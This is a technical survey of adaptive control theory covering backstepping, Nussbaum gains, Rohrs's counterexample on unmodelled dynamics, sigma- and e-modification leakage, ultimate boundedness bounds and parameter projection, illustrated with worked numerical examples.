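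### Backstepping when the uncertainty is out of reach

The smallest plant that violates matching has two states:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + θx₁ and dx₂/dt = u.

The unknown push acts on x₁, but the controller can only push on x₂. Annaswamy and Fradkov date the breakthrough on such problems to the end of the 1980s. It led to a method called backstepping, which, by their count, more than a thousand papers used for adaptive control between 2011 and 2020.

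The designer begins by pretending that x₂ is the control input for the first equation. If it were, x₂ = −(1 + θ̂)x₁ would be a sensible choice. Since x₂ is really a state, the difference z = x₂ + (1 + θ̂)x₁ becomes a second error for the real input u to remove. Now take

V = x₁²/2 + z²/2 + θ̃²/(2Γ)

and work out dV/dt. The terms that contain θ̃ cancel if

dθ̂/dt = Γ[x₁² + (1 + θ̂)x₁z],

and the input

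u = −z − x₁ − (1 + θ̂)(x₂ + θ̂x₁) − x₁(dθ̂/dt)

deals with the rest, leaving dV/dt = −x₁² − z². The last term in u is there because the target for x₂ moves whenever the estimate does.

With more states, the designer repeats the step once for each state between the uncertainty and the input, and the formulas grow quickly. The plant must also have a suitable structure. In the standard form, each equation involves only its own state, the earlier states and the next one, so the designer can work through the equations in order.

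### The Nussbaum gain when the sign is unknown

The sign of the input gain determines which way the control pushes. Suppose the plant is the usual example with θ = 2, dx/dt = x + bu, where the input gain b is either 1 or −1. The standard law assumes that b is positive. If b is −1, the control pushes x away from zero, the larger x makes θ̂ grow faster, and the larger θ̂ makes the push stronger. If x starts at 0.1 and θ̂ at 0, x becomes infinite in about 1.9 seconds in the model.

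For a time it looked as though this assumption might be unavoidable. As *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts, Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilize every plant in a class like this one without knowing the sign. Nussbaum disproved the conjecture in 1983 with a controller that tries both directions. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give a simple version:

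u = N(k)x and dk/dt = x², with N(k) = k sin √k.

As long as x is not zero, k grows, and N(k) swings between positive and negative values of increasing size. The proof that k eventually stops growing uses almost the same calculation as the conserved quantity in the earlier example. Multiplying the plant's equation by x gives

d(x²/2)/dt = [1 + bN(k)]x² = [1 + bN(k)] dk/dt.

If k starts at zero and x₀ is the initial state, integrating and then dividing by k gives

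x²/(2k) = x₀²/(2k) + 1 + b × (the average of N between 0 and k).

The average of N takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values as k grows. So if k grew without bound, the right-hand side would at some point be negative whatever the sign of b. The left-hand side cannot be negative, so k must stay bounded. Since k is the integral of x², Barbalat's lemma then shows that x goes to zero. *Funnel control* (2023) uses the same kind of contradiction.

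The function's average must swing without limit in both directions. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* gives k sin k as an example that fails this test. The function takes arbitrarily large values of both signs, but its average stays close to the range between −1 and 1 because each positive swing largely cancels the negative one before it.

A controller that starts with the wrong sign can let the state grow large before correcting it. Starting from x = 1, the state peaks at about 1.5 if b is −1, because the controller starts with the right sign. If b is 1, x climbs to about 8.4 before N(k) has changed sign and taken effect. The gain N(k) then settles at about −13, although −2 would have been enough to match the model. Annaswamy and Fradkov warn that some methods for relaxing the standard assumptions are not robust because they rely on high gains, and this example shows how such a gain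 can arise.

If b also varies with time, it may weight the positive and negative swings of N unequally, so the proof needs a stronger condition on N. *Adaptive Control with Global Exponential Stability for Parameter-Varying Nonlinear Systems* (2022) uses "enhanced" Nussbaum functions, whose accumulated positive area repeatedly exceeds the accumulated negative area by an arbitrarily large factor, and vice versa. The function k sin √k doesn't qualify, because its two areas stay comparable.

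### Incomplete measurements, disturbances and delays

The matrix law requires every component of the tracking error. For the weight on the spring, that includes de/dt, so a controller that measures only position would have to differentiate its measurement, which amplifies noise. Lindorff and Carroll describe how Parks used a lemma of Kalman's to avoid this for a restricted class of plants. For these plants, the output error alone is enough, because it lags the parameter mismatch by at most a quarter of a cycle at every frequency. The weight on the spring is outside this class because it can lag by almost half a cycle.

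Later methods handle plants with more lag by using an additional error signal or a more elaborate adaptive law. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, these methods still require the plant to have stable zeros. This excludes, for instance, plants whose output first moves the wrong way when the input changes.

Disturbances are harder to exclude because every real plant has them. If d is 0.1, the term −ed can make V rise whenever e is between −0.1 and 0. No term in dV/dt limits θ̃, so the estimate can drift. Lindorff and Carroll report that adaptive gains can grow without limit under a disturbance even though the tracking error stays bounded in theory.

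With unmodelled dynamics, even the size of the extra term has no bound fixed in advance. If an actuator lags, the gap u − v between the delivered and commanded inputs grows when the controller makes faster or larger corrections, which a larger θ̂ causes it to do. In 1982 Rohrs and colleagues showed how this could destabilize an adaptive controller whose stability proof was valid for its design model.

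## Rohrs's counterexample: how a proven controller fails

By 1980 several groups had proved global stability for adaptive controllers of the kind just described. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues tried such controllers on a plant slightly different from the one in the proofs, and the controllers became unstable. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) concluded that "none of the adaptive algorithms considered can be used with confidence" in practical designs. Control engineers call the example Rohrs's counterexample, although it contradicts no theorem. The proofs exclude both the plant's unmodeled dynamics and the disturbance added in most of the runs.

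### A plant with a neglected lag

The designer believes the plant obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u, which engineers write as 2/(s + 1), where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), or dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r. The real plant also contains the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which the design leaves out and which behaves rather like a sluggish actuator. Slow signals come through almost unchanged, about 0.13 seconds late, but a lag of that size is a large part of a fast signal's cycle.

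The controller applies u = k_r r − ky and has to find both gains. If the neglected factor were absent, k_r = 1.5 and k = 1 would reproduce the reference model exactly. With Γ = 1, the Lyapunov argument gives

dk_r/dt = re and dk/dt = −ye, where e = y_m − y.

(Rohrs and colleagues use the opposite signs for e and k.)

In the design model, a constant k makes deviations decay at the rate 1 + 2k, so a larger gain is always at least as safe as a smaller one. The real loop has a limit. With the neglected factor included, its behaviour depends on the roots of

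s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0.

For positive k, this loop is stable only if 31 × 259 = 8,029 exceeds 229 + 458k, so k must stay below about 17. At the limit, the loop oscillates at √259, or about 16.1 radians per second. The plant's output then lags its input by half a cycle (180 degrees), so each correction reinforces the oscillation instead of damping it.

A fixed controller with k = 1 would therefore be very safe, since its gain could rise seventeenfold before the loop became unstable. The adaptive controller starts with the same margin, but its adaptive law includes no limit to keep the gain below 17.

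### The simulated runs

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), the journal version, contains six runs. All start at k_r = 1.14 and k = 0.65, which would give a stable loop if they stayed constant. The disturbance d is an error in the measured output, so the controller receives y + d instead of y.

| Command r | Disturbance d | Result |
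|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability in 20 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within about 80 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output settles, then becomes unstable within about ten minutes |
| 0 | 3 | Output settles, then becomes unstable within about twenty minutes |
| 2 | 0.1 sin 8t | Unstable within about ten minutes, on a plant with a less damped neglected factor |

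In the last run the neglected factor was 100/(s² + 8s + 100). The same stability test gives a limit on k of about 4.4 for that plant, so a disturbance one-fifth as large caused instability in roughly the same time.

The table shows that the same adaptive controller on the same plant can be stable or unstable depending on the command and the disturbance. In a fixed linear loop, disturbances affect the size of the errors but not whether the loop is stable.

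### Failure at the critical frequency

The adaptive law multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product to get a gain. The controller then multiplies this gain by the same signal. If the error and the signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a non-zero average. The gain therefore keeps growing, and the controller's output contains a sine wave whose amplitude grows in proportion to time. Rohrs and colleagues prove that the ratio of output to input in this part of the loop has no upper limit, and they call this part an infinite-gain operator.

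Whether the growing sine wave does harm depends on the lag in the rest of the loop. If the lag is well short of half a cycle, the correction still opposes the error. At 16.1 radians per second the lag is exactly half a cycle, so the correction adds to the error and reinforces the oscillation. In the first run the output and the gains grew steadily until the combined amplification around the loop exceeded one, and then they diverged. The gains were still well within the range in which the linearized equations are stable, so an engineer who checked only their current values would have had no warning.

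The neglected factor pushes the lag past the proof's 90-degree limit, but exceeding that limit doesn't always cause instability. At 8 radians per second the lag is already 133 degrees, and the run with a command at that frequency stayed bounded.

Rohrs and colleagues report that filtering out the fast signals does not solve the basic problem. In their account, a filter on the plant's output leaves it unchanged, while a filter on the error only lowers the frequency that causes trouble.

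### Parameter drift

The runs with a slow or constant disturbance failed through parameter drift instead. The output settled to a steady error and the controller seemed to be working, while k rose slowly until it passed the limit. The single-state plant is simple enough that we can calculate this drift.

As before, take θ = 2, Γ = 10 and a command of zero, so that dθ̂/dt = 10x², but now add a constant disturbance d = 0.5. A square is never negative, so θ̂ can rise but never fall. Start it at the correct value of 2, with x at 0.5, where the disturbance and the control balance. As θ̂ rises, the balance point moves to x = 0.5/(θ̂ − 1). Putting this into the adaptive law gives

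dθ̂/dt ≈ 2.5/(θ̂ − 1)², and therefore (θ̂ − 1)³ ≈ 1 + 7.5t.

The formula is off by about two seconds over the whole run because x takes a moment to reach its balance point. After a minute, θ̂ is about 8.7 and x has fallen to 0.065. In the design model, the estimate grows without limit, but this does no harm because the error shrinks towards zero.

Now suppose that the control takes 0.1 seconds to reach the plant, and the designer has left this delay out. For a constant θ̂ the plant obeys

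dx/dt = x(t) − θ̂x(t − 0.1) + 0.5.

The loop is on the edge of instability when it can sustain an oscillation of constant size around the balance point. This happens when the frequency ω satisfies tan(0.1ω) = ω, which gives ω ≈ 15.0 radians per second and θ̂ = √(1 + ω²) ≈ 15.1. The drifting estimate reaches this value after about 370 seconds, when it is rising by only 0.013 per second. By then x has fallen continuously to about 0.036, or 7 per cent of its starting value, so an engineer watching only the tracking error would have seen steady improvement.

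After that, the oscillation grows, x² grows with it, and the estimate θ̂ rises faster. The law cannot lower θ̂, so the loop cannot recover.

Neither the disturbance nor the delay would cause this failure alone. The disturbance moves the estimate to a value that the delay makes unsafe.

Rohrs and colleagues note that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so drift eventually destabilizes the loop however small the disturbance is. In the single-state example, reducing d to 0.05 delays the instability to about ten hours, and reducing it to 0.005 delays it to about six weeks. Six weeks is much longer than a flight, but a controller in a chemical plant may run for longer.

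### The corrected simulations

The same calculation works for Rohrs's own plant with a zero command and a constant disturbance d, where the feedback gain k obeys dk/dt ≈ d²/(1 + 2k)². With d = 3, k climbs from 0.65 to the limit of 17 in about 800 seconds, which fits the run of roughly twenty minutes in the journal version.

The 1982 paper, however, reported instability from far smaller disturbances, and Rohrs and colleagues remarked on how minute they could be. The paper's constant disturbance was three millionths, which by the calculation above would take about 25 million years to push k past 17. In a report with the same title as the journal paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) thank Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic for finding errors in the earlier simulations. The disturbances in the corrected runs are between about 60,000 and a million times larger.

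The correction doesn't change the mechanism of failure, but it weakens the claim about practice, because a constant error of 3 in the measured output is not small when the command is zero. The conclusion also became milder over the three versions. In 1982 and 1983, Rohrs and colleagues wrote that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods unless someone fixed their response to disturbances. In the 1985 version, they accepted the algorithms where a "safety net", such as switching to a known stable controller, can guarantee stability.

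### What the example proved

The journal printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström immediately after the paper. Åström accepts the simulations but thinks infinite gain is only part of the explanation. He blames the command, because a constant command contains only enough information to determine one parameter and the controller is adjusting two.

With constant gains, Rohrs's plant can eventually follow a constant command exactly only if k_r = k + 0.5. The ideal pair, 1.5 and 1, satisfies this equation, but so does 18.5 and 18, which makes the real loop unstable. If the command never varies, the tracking error gives no basis for choosing between these pairs, and a disturbance can push the gains along the whole line defined by the equation. Åström's remedy is a command that varies slowly enough to avoid exciting the neglected dynamics and strongly enough to outweigh the disturbance. If the command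 doesn't vary this way, the controller can add its own test signal or stop adapting, following what he calls the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

Rohrs and colleagues had partly answered this in their paper. They agree that enough variation, or excitation, can make the loop tolerate some disturbance and modelling error, but warn that the amount it can tolerate may be extremely small. They also note that the sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, which destabilized the loop, counts as sufficient excitation by the usual measure. The command has to be rich at low frequencies in particular. The two sides largely agree on this, and disagree more about who has to guarantee a suitable command. An autopilot's designer does not choose what the pilot asks for, and a pilot who holds a steady course for an hour provides very little excitation. Injecting a test signal would provide enough,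 but it means deliberately disturbing the aircraft.

Hovakimyan and colleagues also call the original explanation incomplete, but they think it exposed a more basic fault: the adaptive controllers of the time could not limit their own bandwidth (roughly, the highest frequency at which a loop still responds strongly). Designers of fixed controllers normally keep the bandwidth below the frequencies where they distrust their model. In Rohrs's design model the bandwidth is 1 + 2k, so when k reaches 17 the bandwidth is 35 radians per second, more than twice the frequency at which the real plant responds half a cycle late. Rohrs and colleagues had made the same complaint in 1982, adding that it was not obvious how to modify the algorithms to control their bandwidth. Hovakimyan and colleagues have a stake in this reading, since their own method puts a filter in the control channel, but the arithmetic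 supports their reading. A poor command lets the gains wander, which is dangerous because the controller has no bandwidth limit.

Two decades after the counterexample was first published, *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) still described it as one that "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms". That description fits the 1982 paper, which argued that infinite gain seemed generic to all of them, but the 1985 paper limits its conclusion to the algorithms as published. Anderson discusses the counterexample alongside other failures, including the MIT rule and bursting, in which long quiet periods end in sudden oscillation. He regards practitioners' distrust of adaptive control as warranted, and argues that confidence depends on explaining each failure and providing a remedy.

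Rohrs's example shows that the proofs of the 1970s could not justify using an adaptive controller, though it doesn't show that every such controller will fail in practice. The proofs gave no indication of how much neglected lag or disturbance the loop could tolerate, whereas an engineer can calculate such a margin in advance for a fixed linear controller.

### The search for a margin

Annaswamy and Fradkov sort the responses of the 1980s into two groups. The first kept the adaptive law and relied on persistent excitation, which requires a command that keeps varying in every relevant way. The second changed the law, for instance by adding leakage, which pulls the parameter estimate back towards a fixed value, or projection, which confines the estimate to a chosen set.

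*Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, describes practically meaningful stability margins as a problem that had remained open since the early 1980s. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) write that most earlier answers to Rohrs's counterexample were qualitative or valid only near a particular operating condition, and that many needed persistent excitation. They prove that projection keeps every signal in the loop bounded for any reference input, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's.

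Another approach is to remove the infinite gain. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves, for an adaptive controller that updates at discrete steps, that the effect of the starting state decays exponentially and the effect of each past disturbance fades over time. This gives the loop a finite gain. By the small gain theorem, a loop is stable if the gains of its parts multiply to less than one, so the controller can tolerate some unmodelled dynamics. If the gain were infinite, the theorem could not guarantee stability with any unmodelled dynamics, however small.

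Recent proofs still have this kind of limit. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability only while the neglected dynamics stay below a fixed threshold, which depends on the plant model, its inverse and the noise. To use the guarantee, an engineer has to know something about the size of the neglected dynamics.

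## Sigma-modification and e-modification: leakage and what "ultimately bounded" promises

The estimate drifted in the single-state example because nothing in the adaptive law could bring it back down. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare this with windup, a familiar fault of controllers that integrate an error. If a disturbance keeps the error from vanishing, the integral grows without limit. One remedy is to let the estimate leak, like a tank with a hole in the bottom. With a steady inflow, the water rises only until it drains as fast as it enters.

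### Sigma-modification

Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control*, added a term that pulls the estimate towards zero in proportion to its size:

dθ̂/dt = −Γxe − Γσθ̂.

Here σ is a small positive constant, and control engineers call the change sigma-modification. (Ioannou and Kokotovic leave Γ out of the new term, which only rescales σ.)

The new law is still a form of gradient descent, now on the sum of σθ̂²/2 and the rate of change of e²/2. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that adding the σθ̂²/2 term is equivalent to L2 regularization, which machine learning uses to keep a model's parameters small.

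With σ = 0.1 and Γ = 10, the example becomes

dx/dt = (1 − θ̂)x + d and dθ̂/dt = 10x² − θ̂.

With d = 0.5, as in the drift calculation, equilibrium requires x = 0.5/(θ̂ − 1) and 10x² = θ̂, so θ̂(θ̂ − 1)² = 2.5. The only real solution is θ̂ ≈ 2.09, which gives x ≈ 0.46. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the drifting estimate eventually made the loop unstable, but this equilibrium is stable for any delay up to about 0.27 seconds.

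### The cost when there is no disturbance

When d is zero, the original law drives x to zero and leaves the estimate wherever it happens to be. With leakage, θ̂ falls while x is close to zero, because nothing offsets the leak. Once θ̂ drops below 1, the controller no longer stabilizes the plant, and x grows until 10x² matches the leak. The loop comes to rest at θ̂ = 1 and |x| = √0.1, or about 0.32, from every starting point except x = 0 exactly. Leakage therefore leaves a permanent error where the original law left none, even though the plant satisfies every assumption of the original proof.

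A smaller σ reduces this error, because the resting |x| in the example is √σ. Ioannou and Kokotovic likewise find an output error of order √σ when the plant has no neglected dynamics. But σ must also be large enough to stop the estimate's drift before it reaches 15.1, where the 0.1-second delay makes the loop unstable. With d = 0.5, the estimate settles at about 7 if σ is 0.001, but passes 15.1 if σ is below about 0.00008. The right σ therefore depends on dynamics that the designer has left out of the model. Ioannou and Kokotovic write that its size "reflects our ignorance" of the neglected lag, and suggest setting it equal to an upper bound on that lag if the designer knows one.

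Weak leakage has another drawback. Take σ = 0.001 with no disturbance, and start at x = 0.01 with the correct estimate of 2. For over two and a half minutes x is practically zero while the estimate leaks away. By the time x has grown back to 0.01, θ̂ is about 0.41. Then x shoots up to about 0.2, six times its eventual resting value of 0.03, before the estimate recovers. More bursts follow, each smaller than the last. Dividing σ by ten postpones the first burst to about 27 minutes but hardly changes its height. (On a real plant, noise would keep x from getting so close to zero, and the burst would come sooner and be smaller.)

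Bursting was already known to occur in adaptive loops with disturbances and too little variation in the command. Hsu and Costa (1987), in *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, showed that the leakage alone can also cause it.

### What leakage could not rescue

Ioannou and Kokotovic tested their law on an unstable plant with one neglected lag. The plant's output y obeys

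dy/dt = 4y + 2z − u, where μ dz/dt = −z + u.

If μ is zero, z equals u and the plant reduces to dy/dt = 4y + u. The control u = −Ky + r then matches the reference model exactly when K = 7. If μ is positive, any constant K between 4 and 1/μ − 4 stabilizes the plant.

With μ = 0.01, σ = 0.06 and the command 3 sin 2t, the tracking error fell and stayed close to zero. With μ = 0.05 the result was similar, but the remaining error was larger. At μ = 0.08 the adaptive controller's error grew without limit whatever the value of σ, although a constant gain of 7 would still have worked, since the upper limit was 8.5.

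Ioannou and Kokotovic then returned to μ = 0.05 and changed the other conditions. A faster command, 3 sin 10t, made the error unbounded with σ at 0, 0.02 or 0.06, but not at 0.08. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that leakage can prevent an instability. A command five times larger, 15 sin 2t, made the error unbounded without leakage and with σ = 0.06. Raising the initial tracking error from 1 to 2.5 made the error unbounded for every σ.

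Their theorem covers only starting points inside a certain region, which shrinks as the neglected lag or the adaptation gain increases, and it requires limits on the size and rate of change of the command. From these starting points, the errors enter a smaller set after a finite time and stay there. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) extends the analysis to bounded disturbances. It examines drift and four other kinds of instability, including one caused by fast adaptation, and gives conditions that rule out all five for plants whose main dynamics have little lag.

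### E-modification

Sigma-modification disturbs the loop even when everything is right. If the tracking error is zero and θ̂ equals the true value of 2, the leak in the example still pulls the estimate down at 2 units per second. Narendra and Annaswamy (1987), in *A new adaptive law for robust adaptation without persistent excitation*, proposed a law in which the leak depends on the error:

dθ̂/dt = −Γxe − Γν|e|θ̂,

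where ν is a positive constant. They describe the error as having a "dual role", since it both drives the adaptation and sets the strength of the leak. When the error is zero the estimate stops changing, so perfect tracking with the correct parameters is again a resting state.

An earlier conference version by Narendra and Annaswamy (1986) states that, without disturbances, this keeps all solutions bounded and, if the command varies richly enough, drives both errors to zero from any starting point.

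The example has a zero command, which doesn't vary at all. With ν = 0.1 and no disturbance it becomes

dx/dt = (1 − θ̂)x and dθ̂/dt = 10|x|(|x| − 0.1θ̂).

Every point with x = 0 is now an equilibrium, and those with θ̂ above 1 are stable, so x can go to zero as it did under the original law. But the loop can also settle at θ̂ = 1 and |x| = 0.1, since these two equilibria attract nearby states.

The starting point determines which of these happens, and a better initial estimate can lead to the worse result. From a very small x and θ̂ = 0, x rises to about 0.34 and then goes to zero, with θ̂ ending at about 1.36. From the same x and θ̂ = 0.5, which is closer to the true value, the response is gentler. The estimate doesn't rise far enough to bring x back to zero, so x settles at 0.1.

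Even a small constant disturbance removes the better outcome. Suppose d = 0.001 and the estimate starts at 2. The disturbance keeps x slightly above zero, which keeps the leak slightly active. After about five minutes the estimate falls to about 1, and x then rises and settles near 0.10, a hundred times the size of the disturbance. With d = 0.5, e-modification does better than sigma-modification did, settling at x ≈ 0.28 and θ̂ ≈ 2.79. A fair comparison, however, would require choosing σ and ν by the same criterion.

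### Leaking towards a better value, or only when necessary

Zero is usually a poor guess for an unknown parameter. If the designer has a prior estimate θ₀, from a wind tunnel for instance, the leak can pull towards that value instead:

dθ̂/dt = −Γxe − Γσ(θ̂ − θ₀).

With θ₀ = 1.8 and σ = 0.1, the undisturbed example settles at x = 0 and θ̂ = 1.8. The permanent error disappears because a constant θ̂ of 1.8 would stabilize the plant without adaptation. With a prior of θ₀ = 0.5, which would not stabilize the plant by itself, the loop would settle at |x| ≈ 0.22. Methods that keep a neural network's weights near their pretrained values use the same kind of pull towards a prior.

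Switching sigma-modification turns the leak on only when the estimate is implausibly large. The designer chooses a limit M and sets σ to zero while |θ̂| is below M. Above M, σ rises gradually, reaching its full value at 2M. If M is at least as large as the true |θ|, the original proof still holds with the leak added. The leak contributes −σθ̃θ̂ to dV/dt, which is negative whenever the leak is on, because the parameter error θ̃ = θ̂ − θ has the same sign as θ̂ when |θ̂| exceeds |θ|. The drawback is that the designer must know how large M needs to be. If M is much too small, the leak is on most of the time and the permanent error returns.

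The table compares these laws on the example, with σ and ν at 0.1 throughout, a prior of 1.8 and M = 3.

| Leakage | Rest with d = 0 | Rest with d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | x = 0, θ̂ above 1 | None: θ̂ grows without limit |
| Towards zero (sigma-modification) | \|x\| = 0.32, θ̂ = 1 | x = 0.46, θ̂ = 2.09 |
| In proportion to the error (e-modification) | x = 0 with θ̂ above 1, or \|x\| = 0.1 with θ̂ = 1 | x = 0.28, θ̂ = 2.79 |
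| Towards a prior estimate | x = 0, θ̂ = 1.8 | x = 0.30, θ̂ = 2.68 |
| Only above a limit (switching) | x = 0, θ̂ between 1 and 3 | x = 0.21, θ̂ = 3.39 |

Another way to vary the leak is to make it depend on the signals in the loop, as Blažič, Matko and Škrjanc do in *A New Leakage Term in the Adaptive Law*. They prove that the system stays globally stable and describe the result as less conservative than sigma-modification.

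### Uniform ultimate boundedness

With leakage, the tracking error is no longer guaranteed to go to zero, so the proof has to establish the weaker property that the errors are uniformly ultimately bounded. This means that they enter a region of fixed size within a finite time and stay there. That time may depend on the size of the initial errors but not on the starting time, which is what "uniformly" means. The size of the region must not depend on either. This makes the property stronger than boundedness, where larger initial errors may lead to permanently larger errors.

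The proof for sigma-modification uses the same V as before:

V = e²/2 + θ̃²/(2Γ).

With the disturbance and the leak included, the terms that the original law cancelled still cancel, and the rate of change is

dV/dt = −e² − ed − σθ̃θ̂.

Because θ̂ = θ̃ + θ, the leak contributes −σθ̃θ̂ = −σθ̃² − σθ̃θ. The first term, which the original proof lacked, pulls V down whenever the parameter error is large.

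Two terms of uncertain sign remain, −ed and −σθ̃θ. For any two numbers a and b, the product ab is at most a²/2 + b²/2, since (a − b)² is never negative. Applying this to both terms gives

dV/dt ≤ −e²/2 − σθ̃²/2 + d²/2 + σθ²/2.

In the example, Γ = 10, σ = 0.1, θ = 2 and d is at most 0.5 in size. The first two terms are then −e²/2 − 0.05θ̃², which is exactly −V, and the last two are at most 0.125 + 0.2. Therefore

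dV/dt ≤ −V + 0.325.

Whenever V is above 0.325, it falls. More precisely, V is at most 0.325 plus its initial excess over 0.325 times e⁻ᵗ (here e is the base of natural logarithms), so V ends up as close to 0.325 as one likes, or below it. Since e²/2 and 0.05θ̃² are each at most V, this means that eventually

|e| ≤ 0.81 and |θ̃| ≤ 2.55.

If x starts at 10 and the estimate starts at the correct value, V starts at 50, and the inequality implies that both errors are within these limits after at most 13 seconds.

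Under the constant disturbance, the loop settles at |e| = 0.46 and θ̃ = 0.09. The proven limit on the tracking error, 0.81, is less than twice the actual value, while the limit on the parameter error is about 28 times the actual value. But the limits have to cover every disturbance of size up to 0.5, including ones that vary in the most harmful way, as well as the approach to the resting point. If x and θ̂ start at zero and the disturbance is a constant 0.5, x peaks at about 0.69, fairly close to the limit of 0.81, before it settles at 0.46.

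Better algebra cannot improve the limit on V, because at x = 0.5 and θ̂ = 0, with d = 0.5, V is exactly 0.325 and its rate of change is zero. A tighter result needs a different V or a different method. For instance, Shin and colleagues rewrite the error equations so that a computer can search for a better Lyapunov function, and they obtain smaller bounds and better estimates of the convergence rate than the standard analysis does.

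The bounds can also change in the opposite direction from the actual errors. For a general σ, V eventually comes down to (d² + σθ²)/(2c), where c is the smaller of 1 and Γσ. The table shows this bound for the example.

| σ | Actual \|x\| at rest, d = 0 | Actual x and θ̂ at rest, d = 0.5 | Proven limit on \|e\|, disturbances up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.46 and 2.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 and 3.63 | 1.70 |
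| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.08 and 6.98 | 5.04 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.04 and 14.2 | 15.8 |

As σ shrinks, the resting error falls but the proven limit grows. Choosing σ to minimize the proven limit would therefore give a much stronger leak than the resting errors justify. But minimizing the resting error would be worse, because that error doesn't include the bursts, and the system in the last row is close to instability with a delay of 0.1 seconds.

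E-modification gives a slightly different guarantee. For the example with ν = 0.1, the same kind of calculation leads to

dV/dt ≤ −|e| [|e| + 0.1(θ̂ − 1)² − 0.6].

The bracket is positive outside a bounded region, so V cannot rise outside that region, and both errors stay bounded. But V doesn't have to fall when the tracking error is zero, because of the factor |e|. Without a disturbance, x = 0 and θ̂ = 100 is an equilibrium, although a gain of 100 is far above what the 0.1-second delay would permit. So without a disturbance, the estimate stays bounded from each starting point, but no single bound eventually holds for all starting points.

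### What the bound leaves open

Ultimate boundedness describes the errors after some finite time and allows any finite transient before that. In the example, the inequality for V limits the transient, because V never exceeds the larger of its initial value and 0.325. But calculating that limit in advance requires a bound on the initial parameter error, and that bound may be large. Suppose the loop is at rest under the disturbance of 0.5 when damage suddenly raises θ from 2 to 10. x rises from 0.46 to about 2.6 within a third of a second, then settles at about 0.97. The old limit of 0.81 no longer applies because it assumed θ = 2, and the new limit is 3.2.

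The engineer also has to compare the region with what the plant can withstand. If the plant breaks when |x| reaches 0.6, the theorem is still correct but does not guarantee safety. The resting error of 0.46 does not guarantee it either, because the run that started from zero passed 0.6 before settling. To make the region small enough, the engineer might have to retune σ, use a better prior or reduce the disturbance, and sometimes none of these is enough.

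Inside the region, the errors need not settle. *Bifurcations and chaos in a periodically forced prototype adaptive control system* (Kuznetsov and Piccardi, 1994) studied a first-order plant with sigma-modification and a periodic disturbance or command. All trajectories remained bounded, as the theory predicts, but some were chaotic. Two runs of such a loop could behave quite differently even if they started almost identically.

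The bound also guarantees little about the estimate's accuracy. With sigma-modification, it allows a parameter error of up to 2.55, so for θ = 2 the estimate θ̂ could lie anywhere between −0.55 and 4.55. The resting estimate of 2.09 is close to the true value only because of the disturbance's size. With the same θ, the estimate settles at 1 when there is no disturbance and at about 2.87 when there is a constant disturbance of 1.

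That range also includes estimates below 1, at which the controller would not stabilize the plant if adaptation stopped. The loop can stay at such an estimate indefinitely. With d = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, one stable equilibrium is x ≈ −0.24 with θ̂ ≈ 0.59. It is stable only because the estimate keeps adapting. If x moves away from zero, the estimate rises and pushes x back, and if x moves towards zero, the estimate falls and lets x move away again. If an engineer froze the estimate there as a precaution, any small deviation from the equilibrium would double about every 1.7 seconds.

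So an engineer can't judge the loop's safety by treating its present gain as fixed. Hussain (2019), in *Robust Adaptive Control w/ applications in flight control*, points out that gain and phase margins, the usual measures of how much error a fixed linear loop can tolerate, are not defined during adaptation.

The calculation also assumed that d never exceeds 0.5. Neglected dynamics, such as a delay, act like a disturbance with no such limit, because their effect grows with x and θ̂, which the designer has yet to prove bounded. Hussain calls this a state-dependent disturbance and says it makes global boundedness extremely difficult to show. Ioannou and Kokotovic avoided this circularity by restricting the starting points, and proofs for neural network controllers also cover only some states.

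## Parameter projection: keeping estimates inside a known set

With leakage, the designer has to guess how strongly to pull on the estimate. Engineers often know a range that must contain the true parameter, which is more useful than that guess. Parameter projection builds this range into the adaptive law. The original law applies unchanged until the estimate nears the edge of the range, where projection removes the part of the update that would take the estimate outside.

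### The smooth projection operator

The crudest version sets dθ̂/dt to zero when the estimate is at its limit and the adaptive law would move it further out. This makes the law discontinuous, which complicates the proofs. *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems* (Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy, 2012) analyses a version that slows the estimate gradually instead.

The designer chooses a convex function f of the estimate. The inner set contains the estimates for which f is at most 0, and the outer set those for which f is at most 1. Let y be the rate of change that the original law asks for. The new law is dθ̂/dt = Proj(θ̂, y), where

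Proj(θ̂, y) = y − f(θ̂) ∇f (∇fᵀy) / ‖∇f‖² if f(θ̂) > 0 and ∇fᵀy > 0,

and Proj(θ̂, y) = y otherwise. The gradient ∇f points straight out of the set, so ∇f(∇fᵀy)/‖∇f‖² is the outward component of y. The law removes a fraction f of that component. The fraction rises from nothing at the edge of the inner set to all of it at the edge of the outer set.

A common choice of f makes both sets balls around zero:

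f(θ̂) = (‖θ̂‖² − M²) / (2εM + ε²).

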